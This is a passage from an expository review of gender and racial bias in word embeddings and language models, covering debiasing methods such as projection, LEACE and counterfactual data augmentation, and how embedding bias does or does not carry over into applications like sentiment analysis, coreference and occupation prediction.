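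Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a simpler rule. They calculated one direction from pairs that are gendered by definition, such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". A word loses its gender only if it leans further along the second direction than along the first. They then counted how many strongly gendered analogies still held after projection:

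| How the words were chosen | Appropriate analogies kept | Stereotyped analogies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's list | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Comparison of two directions | 94.9% | 36.7% |

Both rows used the same projection, so the whole difference comes from the choice of words. With the classifier's list, the repair did roughly the opposite of what its designers intended. The earlier fall from 19 to 6 percent hid this because those figures were based on newly generated pairs and didn't show whether the old analogies still held. The comparison probably favors the new rule somewhat, since the rule uses stereotyped pairs like the ones it is supposed to break up. Even so, more than a third of the stereotyped analogies survived.

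### Learning what to remove

If ten hand-picked pairs miss most of the gender information, a program might find the rest. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to distinguish the 7,500 most male-leaning words in a GloVe embedding, the 7,500 most female-leaning words, and 7,500 neutral ones. They removed the directions it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times.

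By the end of the removal process, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words with only 49.3 percent accuracy, down from 100 percent. The clusters had also disappeared. Removing learned directions worked much better than removing chosen ones. Accuracy was 54.4 percent after removing ten learned directions, but still 80.7 percent after removing the directions defined by the ten familiar word pairs.

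However, a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered the words' original gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original lean and the lean of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg used can also draw curved boundaries, but it did no better than chance on these vectors, so one classifier's failure to find gender is weak evidence that the gender is gone.

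Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got the same protection against linear classifiers by removing only one direction, the difference between the average female-leaning vector and the average male-leaning one. They needed to remove two directions when they included a neutral group. A neural network could still recover the words' former gender with 81.6 percent accuracy. Ravfogel's repeated projection had produced larger gains on WEAT and a word similarity test, but Haghighatkhah's group reproduced those gains by adding random projections after their own, so the gains had little to do with gender.

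*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same average vector. With two groups, removing one direction is enough to make the averages equal. Repeated projection removes hundreds of directions partly because of how it chooses them. Each round chooses a direction based on the words near the boundary between the groups, which can miss the difference between their averages.

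The arrow between the averages is a different direction from the one between "he" and "she". The invented example used earlier to explain compression shows this. Each word had a gender score and a context score, which were (−1, −1) for "midwife" and "governess" and (1, 1) for "engineer" and "mechanic". Setting the gender scores to zero leaves the first two words at −1 on the context score and the other two at 1, so the context score still separates the groups. The arrow between the group averages is diagonal because the groups differ on both scores. Removing that direction moves all four words to (0, 0), which erases the gender information along with every other difference between "midwife" and "mechanic".

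Much of the gender information that can be recovered from an embedding seems to lie in what the words are about, because "she" appears more often in the corpus in text about some subjects than others.

### Equal averages and their price

*LEACE* also gives a formula for the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and W is the whitening step described earlier, which makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that varies with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Among all methods that shift and linearly transform the vectors, this one moves them least on average.

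The formula's guarantee holds, but it is limited. In a test on BERT's vectors for short biographies, the gap between how often a classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 when the formula was applied. It rose back to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered vectors. One possible reason is a weakness that Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed: gender can be undetectable across a whole collection of biographies and still detectable among the nurses' biographies alone.

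He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is more than an oversight. Suppose that 80 percent of the women in a collection are nurses and 20 percent are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. Suppose also that male and female nurses have the same average vector N, and male and female surgeons the same average S. Then the averages for all women and all men are

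women: 0.8 N + 0.2 S

men: 0.2 N + 0.8 S

These differ by 0.6 (N − S), so they are equal only if N equals S, in which case no linear classifier can tell nurses from surgeons. Hiding gender both overall and within each profession therefore also removes the linear information about profession.

He and colleagues tested this on images, but the algebra applies to any vectors. After erasure with the LEACE formula, all four image models they tested on photographs of faces still revealed the hidden attribute among pictures that shared the other label. They propose erasing within each group instead. In the example, this would hide gender among the nurses and among the surgeons, but gender could still be guessed from the profession.

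None of these guarantees covers non-linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) targets them by using a neural network's gradients to choose each projection. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every such classifier without damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

### Swapping the words in the corpus

One can also change the text before training. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which copies the corpus, swaps the gendered words in the copy, and trains on both versions. For example, "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "The man cleaned the kitchen" in the copy. Unlike removing influential articles, this method keeps all the original text.

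First names complicate the method of adding a copy of the corpus with its gendered words swapped. Swapping every gendered word would produce sentences in which Elizabeth is a king, so a refined version leaves a word unchanged if it refers to a named person. But then "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" is copied as it stands, and the corpus links "he" with "executive" twice. Some researchers replace names with placeholders during training, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) argues that the names and their associations return as soon as the system processes real text.

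Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped names too. Using American records of births since 1880, they matched 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that were about as common and about as specific to one gender. They matched names by frequency because if "James" were replaced with a rare name such as "Sybil", "Sybil" would take over the male contexts. They also replaced the doubled corpus with a single one in which each document has a 50% chance of being swapped, because nearly every word in a doubled corpus occurs an even number of times, unlike in natural text.

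These are their WEAT effect sizes for the link between men and maths or science, as opposed to the arts:

| Treatment | News, maths | News, science | Wikipedia, maths | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Swapped copy added | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Half the documents swapped, with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Projection (two directions) | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
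| Projection, with names equalised | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

On this test, swapping is no better than projection, and the simple version of swapping has almost no effect on Wikipedia. This is surprising because swapping brought all ten biased occupations into the unbiased range in the experiment by Rekabsaz's team. The two results may not conflict, since a WEAT effect size can stay high even when every association has shrunk.

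Swapping names cut the agreement between the clusters and the words' former gender by an average of 49 percent across the two corpora. No other treatment that Hall Maudslay and colleagues tried reduced it significantly, including simple swapping, which gives "he" and "she" nearly the same neighbours. A group of words can evidently keep its former gender without any link to a pronoun. Names are part of the reason, since they associate the words around them with a gender. About half of the agreement remained even after names were swapped, most likely because swapping doesn't change the subject matter, so "nurse" still appears in text about hospitals.

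### Two identities at once

Most of this research treats gender by itself. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied projection to more than 1,600 combinations of a gender term and a race term. They built a vector for each combination by adding the two words' vectors or joining them end to end. They removed directions for warmth and competence instead of a gender direction, drawing on a theory in social psychology that people judge groups by these two traits. They found each direction from fifteen pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "fake" for warmth or "able" and "unable" for competence.

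The method reportedly keeps the embeddings coherent. For combinations of identities, the coherence score was at least 0.997 out of 1 with word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch. However, the vectors completed only 2 to 14 percent of the test analogies correctly. In word2vec and GloVe, accuracy on these analogies was lower for combinations than for single identities.

The coherence score compares how the identities rank by similarity to words for warmth and competence before and after the projection. A score near 1 means that the ranking hardly changed, which would also happen if the stereotypes had survived, so it is hard to treat a high score as a success. The results include no measure of the remaining bias, but running Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on the 1,600 combinations would be an easy way to check for it.

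## How does the bias reach applications?

An embedding's bias affects people only when another program takes the vectors as input and learns to rely on the biased part of them. Researchers have measured this in programs that score text as positive or negative, identify whom a pronoun refers to, or predict occupations from biographies. They have also found similar bias in programs that use no embedding. A bias score calculated from the vectors is often a poor predictor of how an application will behave.

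### From a vector to a decision

A simple text classifier starts by turning a text into one list of numbers, for example by averaging the vectors of its words. It then multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

score = v · x + b

Here x is the averaged vector, v is the list of weights and b is a constant. If two texts of n words differ in only one word, whose vector is x₁ in one text and x₂ in the other, their scores differ by

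v · (x₁ − x₂) / n

The gap depends on both the vectors and the classifier's weights. Two first names may have very different vectors, but swapping them does not change the output if the classifier gives no weight to those differences.

The last step is usually a threshold or a ranking, and either can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different outcome. With a cutoff of 0.500, a program accepts an applicant who scores 0.501 and rejects one who scores 0.499.

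*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* gives a hypothetical example of bias in search ranking. Someone searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory has 127 pages that are identical except for the students' names. The search engine ranks John's page above Mary's because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names. The embedding also helps the engine match pages that don't contain the words of the query, for example by placing "graduate research assistant" near "phd student".

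As an invented example, suppose each page has 50 words and the engine scores a page by the average similarity of its words to the query. "John" has a similarity of 0.15 and "Mary" has 0.10. The other 49 words are the same, so John's page scores 0.001 higher and always ranks above Mary's. Names alone would determine the order of all 127 pages, and a first screen of ten results would show the ten students whose names are closest to computing. A gap of 0.001 would rarely matter among pages that differ in dozens of other words. The example shows how a bias could decide a ranking when pages are otherwise identical, but not how often that happens in real searches.

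### "My name is Shaniqua"

The 2017 ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* builds a working sentiment program from standard parts. It uses GloVe vectors, which were trained on web pages, to train a classifier to distinguish the positive and negative words in a published list. The classifier correctly labels about 95 percent of the words held back from training. The program scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, with zero as the midpoint between positive and negative.

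| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

A program that labelled sentences as positive or negative would give Emily's and Shaniqua's introductions opposite labels. Averaging also shrinks the gap between the names. Each introduction has four words, so the names' own scores must differ by about 10.8, roughly the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

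The tutorial then tests 153 typically white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim names. A name's group accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, far more than chance would be likely to produce. The groups' scores still overlapped a good deal. For instance, "Hank" scored 0.39 and "Mohammed" scored 0.83.

The published list that supplied the labels contains words such as "easygoing" and "sin", not first names, so the skew must come from the vectors. Part of it may reflect word frequency, since van Loon and colleagues attributed the link between Black names and unpleasant words in the tweets they studied to the rarity of the names. That would be a measurement error for a researcher who studies attitudes, but it would not change the program's output for a person called Shaniqua.

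Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, used the same list of positive and negative words but compared three embeddings. Their classifier estimated how likely each of a set of nationality terms was to be a negative word. They rescaled these probabilities so that they added up to 1, and measured how far the resulting shares were from equal:

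bias = Σ p × log(p × t)

Here p is one term's share and t is the number of terms. The score is zero if the classifier treats all nationalities as equally negative. With two terms and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the score would be 0.19.

| Terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religions | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The labels and the type of classifier were the same every time, so the differences come from the embeddings. The embeddings differ in both their corpora and their training methods, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. ConceptNet's makers had also tried to reduce stereotypes in their vectors.

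Neither experiment tested a commercial product. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) claimed that one such product, Perspective API, already worked in the same way. Perspective API is a service from an offshoot of Google that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The claim is a critic's description of the service, which is weaker evidence than a test of its output.

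### Which one is "she"?

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she", but a program that relies on stereotypes will do better with "he".

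The stereotypes come from American job statistics. An occupation counts as female if women hold most of the jobs, so "nurse" (90 percent women) is female and "carpenter" (2 percent) is male. This rule also makes "accountant" female, at 61 percent, and "salesperson" male, at 48 percent.

In half of the test's design, as in the sentence about the physician, a program has to understand the situation. In the other half, grammar gives the answer away, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." The researchers tested three systems and compared their F1 scores, which penalise both missed links and wrong ones, on sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. These are the gaps, in points out of 100:

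| System | Gap when meaning decides | Gap when grammar helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 39.2 | 21.3 |
| Statistical features | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Neural network with GloVe | 26.6 | 13.5 |

The average is 21.1 points. Another 2018 paper, also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, used a different set of sentences to confirm gender bias in three publicly available systems, and found that the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

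The system with the largest gaps doesn't use an embedding. It looks up nouns in lists that show how often each one appears in male and female contexts in large corpora. The gender skew in a corpus can therefore reach an application through plain counts.

For the neural network, Zhao and colleagues changed the vectors and the training text separately. The training text is OntoNotes, a standard collection in which people have marked who is who. More than 80 percent of the people it mentions with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. The researchers replaced names with placeholders, then tried vectors with the gender direction removed, a second copy of the training text with the genders swapped, and both together:

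| Version of the neural network | Gap when meaning decides | Gap when grammar helps | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Placeholders for names | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Placeholders, repaired vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Placeholders, swapped copy added | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| Placeholders, both repairs | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

Repairing the vectors alone reduces the gap of 21.3 points by 13.4, and adding the swapped text alone reduces it by 15.4. These reductions add up to 28.8, more than the whole gap, so one can't assign one part of the bias to the embedding and the rest to the training text. Multiplying the effects fits better. The first repair leaves 37 percent of the gap and the second leaves 28 percent, so together they would leave about 10 percent, or 2.2 points. The actual remaining gap was 1.1 points. One would expect the effects to multiply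 given the formula for the score, because a gendered vector has an effect only if training has put weight on gender.

The repaired vectors succeed on WinoBias even though removing the gender direction leaves words with the same stereotype close together. This is because WinoBias tests the link between an occupation and a pronoun, which is the link that the repair targets. A program that sorted job descriptions by topic might benefit much less. The researchers also describe the change as replacing GloVe with debiased vectors. If those vectors came from another embedding, part of the improvement could be due to the switch rather than the debiasing.

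WinoBias sentences are designed to be hard. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Stereotypes had little effect when the text contained enough other clues, so the 26.6-point gap on WinoBias doesn't mean that the network gets a quarter of its everyday decisions about women wrong.

### Finding the surgeons

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a task closer to recruitment. They collected 397,340 short online biographies covering 28 occupations, each beginning with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed this sentence and trained programs to predict the occupation from the rest.

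The researchers represented the text in three ways. The simplest, called a bag of words, records only which words appear, and each word gets its own weight. The second averages the word embeddings, and the third feeds the embeddings to a neural network that processes the words in order. For each occupation, the researchers then compared the share of men whose occupation the program identified correctly with the share of women.

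With the bag of words, the program recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the surgeons it found was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

or 11.6 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that this always happens when the program recognises the smaller group less often. They call it compounding. If past discrimination helped cause the original imbalance, they argue, a recruiter who uses the program adds to an existing injustice, even without intending to treat anyone differently.

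The effect grows with repeated use. If the surgeons found in one round become the candidates for the next, and the recognition rates stay the same, women's share drops from 11.6 percent to 9.2 and then to 7.2. In the researchers' own simulation, the gap between men's and women's recognition rates widens as women become rarer. The simulation assumes that everyone the program misses drops out for good and that nobody new arrives. Real labour markets are less closed, but an online recruiter can't contact someone whose profile they never see.

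Across the 28 occupations, the gap in recognition correlated with women's share of the biographies, at 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. The bag of words produced a similar correlation to the others without using embeddings, so the biographies themselves are enough to produce the pattern.

The embeddings made a difference in another test. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, swapped "he" with "she" and similar words, and counted how many predictions changed:

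| Representation | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% |
| Neural network with embeddings | 4.6% |

The figure is probably high because swapping a pronoun shifts every number in the average, including numbers that the classifier uses to predict the occupation, whereas a bag of words can give "she" its own weight. The neural network uses the same embeddings as the averaging method but can learn which words to ignore, so an embedding's effect depends heavily on the classifier that uses it. The changes in predicted occupation followed familiar stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier recognised as rappers only after their pronouns were changed to male ones, 14.7 percent had first been labelled models.

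Deleting names and pronouns before training reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But the correlations with women's share fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. A classifier could still predict a person's gender from the remaining text, with 65.5 percent accuracy using the bag of words and 68.2 percent using the neural network. Random guessing would have been right half the time in this sample. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" helped the most.

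The researchers then gave ordinary biographies to a network trained on text without pronouns. It placed a lot of attention on "she", even though the word had never appeared in its training data. They attribute this to the embedding. A bag-of-words model would have ignored "she" because it would have had no weight for it. The embedding thus restored a clue that its users had tried to remove, by the same process that lets a program recognise "gloomy" after training on "dreary".

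### Always picking the likelier answer

A classifier can strengthen a skew in its training data even if its input does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed this with photographs in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a program on pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For cooking, men's share fell from 33 percent in the training labels to 16 percent in the program's predictions for new pictures.

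To see how this can happen, suppose the program can tell a cook's gender in only half of the pictures. In those, it correctly reports that 67 percent of the cooks are women. In each unclear picture, "woman" is the better guess, so it guesses "woman" every time. The overall share of women is then the average of 67 and 100 percent, or 83.5 percent, which is close to the figure that Zhao and colleagues observed. A program that guessed "woman" in only 67 percent of the unclear pictures would preserve the original share but make more mistakes.

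Across 212 activities, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had more than 70 percent. Men's share fell from 40 to 12 percent for "serving" and rose from 88 to 100 percent for "tuning". The change varied a lot between activities, and only 46 percent of them became more skewed. In a second set of pictures, labelled with objects such as forks and snowboards, the average increase was 3.6 points.

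These programs worked from image features and used no word embeddings. The researchers also corrected them without changing the features, by requiring the predicted share of men for each label to stay within 5 percentage points of the training share. On new pictures, this cut the amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The original skew remains because the correction only aims to match the training data.

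For text, this kind of exaggeration would add to any that comes from the embedding, so a more skewed output is not by itself evidence of a more skewed embedding.

### Does a more biased embedding make a more biased application?

Researchers call bias intrinsic if they measure it in the vectors and extrinsic if they measure it in the behaviour of an application. In many studies on reducing bias in embeddings, researchers report only intrinsic scores such as WEAT and assume that applications will become less biased too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research that had confirmed this assumption, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

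They started with ordinary word2vec and fastText embeddings and made less biased and more biased versions of them. In one method, they deleted either some stereotyped sentences or some sentences that contradicted the stereotype before training on the corpus. In the other, they moved the trained vectors, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores, trained an application on the vectors and measured how differently it treated the groups. The applications were coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets.

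No relationship between WEAT scores and performance gaps held across all the experiments. On WinoBias, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the gap for word2vec embeddings, but no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the combined results showed no relationship because two opposite trends cancelled out. A higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the program catches) when the researchers had moved the vectors, and with a smaller gap when they had edited the corpus. Two embeddings with the same WEAT score can therefore behave differently depending on how they were modified. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

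The choice of embedding still affected the outcome, but in a way that WEAT didn't capture. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful) was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower for men.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of score had been measuring different things. The WEAT lists compare maths with the arts, for instance, while WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the application's own test data. These are the rank correlations for gender with word2vec:

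| Gap in the application (F1) | WEAT with the application's words | WEAT with its original lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, meaning decides | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| WinoBias, grammar helps | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 |

With matching words, the vectors predict the gap in coreference very well. But Katô and Miyao also used the matching words, along with their close neighbours, to make the embeddings more or less biased. The high correlations therefore come from embeddings in which they had deliberately moved "physician" and "secretary" relative to "he" and "she". This is good evidence that moving those words changes how a program resolves pronouns, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings.

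Even with matching words, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to a gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. That is close to the 7.9-point gap that remained when Zhao and colleagues repaired the vectors but not the training text. Both gaps probably come from the skew in OntoNotes.

Katô and Miyao couldn't establish why hate speech behaves differently. They suggest that WinoBias, like WEAT, depends on links between particular words, whereas a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. A program has to learn from labelled tweets when such a word does make a tweet hateful, so the labels can affect the result more.

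Later studies of language models are also divided. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic scores from a single dataset and found that it vanished (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic score came from a different dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for both scores and found that biases carry over when people adapt a model by giving it instructions. According to the review of earlier work in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), the link tends to be weak when developers retrain a model for a task and stronger when they only give it instructions, perhaps because further training lets the task data override the original associations.

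One experiment in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a model without further training. It scores 1,000 photographs of Black women by how close their vectors are to positive and negative words, then checks whether the texts the model retrieves for each photograph are positive or negative. Retrieval relies on much the same similarities as the first score, so one would expect the two to agree. Decisions depend less directly on these similarities, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports in its title that a model's associations with status do not reliably predict its decisions.

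### People written about and people writing

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) examines another assumption, that a model with negative associations about a group will also work less well for users from that group. WinoBias can't test this because it looks at how a model handles the people mentioned in a sentence, not how well it works for the person who wrote the sentence.

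In one thought experiment, a country has four groups of people, from its north, east, south and west. Southerners use the word "northern" when they complain, and northerners never use it. A sentiment program trained on everyone's text learns to treat "northern" as negative. If its makers remove this association, the program gets worse at recognising southerners' complaints. It gets no better for northerners, because they don't use the word.

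Removing an association helps users who belong to a group only if they use the words for their group more often than other people do, or use them differently. Cabello and colleagues cite several studies in which people outside a group mentioned it more often than its members did. On Twitter, for example, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did. The main exception is slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

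They also compared 13 language models, using three measures of gender bias and a test of how well each model predicted the words that men and women chose to fill blanks in sentences. A model's bias scores didn't predict the difference between how well it did for men and for women. This experiment is weaker evidence than the thought experiment because that difference was never larger than 1.63 points, the three bias measures often gave conflicting results, and 13 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

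The thought experiment omits the harm that the sentiment program can do to people who never use it. If a company uses the program to sort news about northern towns, northerners have reason to object to the association.

### What can an audit of the vectors establish?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT useful for describing the texts people write, but advise against using it to judge applications. An auditor who finds a strong association between "nurse" and "she" has good reason to test a program that uses the vectors, especially if the program links people to occupations. A score near zero doesn't justify skipping the test, because Katô and Miyao found a 10-point gap at a score of zero.

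Testing the application directly takes more work. An auditor can swap names or pronouns in real inputs and count how many decisions change, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. This test would miss a program that treats two groups differently because of their hobbies or former schools, so the auditor should also compare error rates between groups. That requires data labelled with both the correct answer and the group, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say is scarce. To find the source of a bias, the auditor can retrain the program with different vectors and then with different task data, as in the WinoBias experiment.

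*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten application tests on ten leading language models. The tests detected bias but didn't agree on which models were more biased. A company that picks the model with the best score on one test may find that a different model scores best on another.

### Where static embeddings are still in use

In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote that static embeddings came with many software toolkits and were part of many real-world applications. Large language models have since become the usual basis for new language software, though static vectors such as Carlson and colleagues' 2025 set remain an option for small projects.

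Researchers also still use word embeddings to study texts. Ono and colleagues list studies that apply WEAT and related tests to clinical notes, legal opinions, court proceedings and two centuries of books, though some of these tests use contextual embeddings instead of static ones. These studies draw conclusions directly from the associations between vectors, without a classifier. An error caused by word frequency or the geometry of the vectors therefore directly affects what the researchers report about doctors, judges or the past.

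## Do today's language models pick up bias in the same way?

Language models learn stereotypes from text much as word embeddings do, but what they write also depends on later training. When one family of open models had been trained only on their training corpus, women appeared in most occupations even less often in the models' text than in the corpus. After further training, women appeared more often than in the corpus, although construction workers were still mostly male. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models because the corpus is secret.

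### What carries over

A language model learns by predicting words from the text around them. GPT models predict the next word or word fragment, and BERT fills in blanked-out words. The model first looks up each word or fragment in a table of vectors, which works like a static embedding. Its layers then adjust each vector to fit the passage, so "nurse" can have one vector in a sentence about a man and another in a sentence about a woman.

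Next-word training also turns strong patterns in text statistics into directions. But the table in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simplified model shows only whether a word ever follows a given stretch of text, not how often. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times as often as "he" does, both words get the same entry. The ratio can affect only a part of the model's scores that stays finite, while the part that reflects the yes-or-no table keeps growing during training. The theory therefore explains why a model has a direction for gender better than it explains how far "nurse" lies along it.

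Language models also have far more adjustable numbers than word embeddings do. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 7 billion, 37 times as many as the 500-dimensional embeddings that Levy and Goldberg trained. The extra numbers leave more room for exceptions, such as an occupation that is less female than the words around it suggest. But language models also train on more text, which for OLMo 7B was 2.46 trillion word fragments.

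### ELMo and its two gender directions

ELMo, from 2018, was one of the first widely used models to produce contextual embeddings. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* gives these pronoun counts for its training corpus:

| | All uses | Near stereotypically male jobs | Near stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, his, him | 5,300,000 | 170,000 | 81,000 |
| she, her | 1,600,000 | 33,000 | 36,000 |

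Male pronouns are more than three times as common as female ones overall, and they are more common even near stereotypically female jobs. The stereotype shows up after correcting for how common the pronouns are, as PMI does. About 2.3 percent of female pronouns appear near stereotypically female jobs, compared with 1.5 percent of male pronouns. Near stereotypically male jobs, the figures are 2.1 percent of female pronouns and 3.2 percent of male pronouns. A model can learn both the general shortage of women and the stereotyped division of jobs from this corpus.

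To find out how ELMo represents gender, the researchers swapped the gendered words in 400 sentences and calculated how the vectors of the occupations changed. The changes lay mainly along two directions, whereas GloVe has one gender direction. One direction separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". A contextual model can therefore represent a particular nurse as a man while still associating nursing with women.

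The researchers also trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation alone. It was right for 95.1 percent of the men and 80.6 percent of the women. The test used 62 sentences, each in a male and a female version, so the gap is about nine sentences. A classifier that predicts "male" whenever the vector is unclear would produce the same gap, so the result doesn't prove that ELMo stores less information about women.

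ELMo also carried bias into an application. WinoBias tests whether a program links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, and the gap is how much better the program scores on sentences that match stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. When the program had to use meaning to link the pronoun, the gap was 29.6 points with ELMo and GloVe, compared with 26.6 for an earlier program using GloVe alone. When grammar was enough to identify the right occupation, the gap fell from 13.5 points to 7.1. Contextual vectors apparently helped when the sentence contained a clear clue, and otherwise the program relied on stereotypes about as much as before. Training it on an additional gender-swapped copy of its data cut the 29.6-point gap to 1.0 point.

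### When a woman is a plumber

*Is She Even Relevant?*, a May 2026 study of Dutch, tested whether clearly stating someone's gender can override the stereotype. The researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, which total about 26 million words. They collected the model's vectors for words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen) in many sentences and trained a linear classifier to separate male words from female ones. The classifier's accuracy settled at about 92 percent, and its weights defined a gender direction.

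They then gave the model 5,148 sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked whether the vector for the occupation fell on the male or the female side. The side matched the person's gender in 82.5 percent of the sentences that fit Dutch job statistics and in 43.7 percent of those that went against them.

Many Dutch occupations have a general form and a form with a female ending, such as "verpleger" and "verpleegster" for a nurse. With a female ending, the vector fell on the female side in 83 percent of the sentences about women in mostly male jobs and 97 percent of those about women in mostly female jobs. The accuracies for the general forms imply these shares on the female side:

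| Occupation, general form | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female | 60% | 60% |

Changing "the man" to "the woman" made almost no difference. The result depended on the occupation and, where there was one, on its ending.

This is strong evidence about the direction the researchers tested, but the model may have stored the person's gender elsewhere. They found their direction using words that are male or female by definition, like "king" and "queen". ELMo used a separate direction for the gender of the person in the sentence, and this test would miss a similar direction in BERT. Training a second classifier to predict the person's gender from the occupation vectors would show whether they contain that information. The corpus is also tiny by current standards, so a larger model might make better use of the sentence.

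### Chat models that pass the obvious tests

After training a chat model on the corpus, developers usually train it on example answers, then on judgements of which of two answers is better, called preference training. One aim of this further training is to stop the model from producing openly prejudiced text.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer it, for example, GPT-4 said so 98 percent of the time. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test into a written task. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each. For school subjects, the score is

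bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

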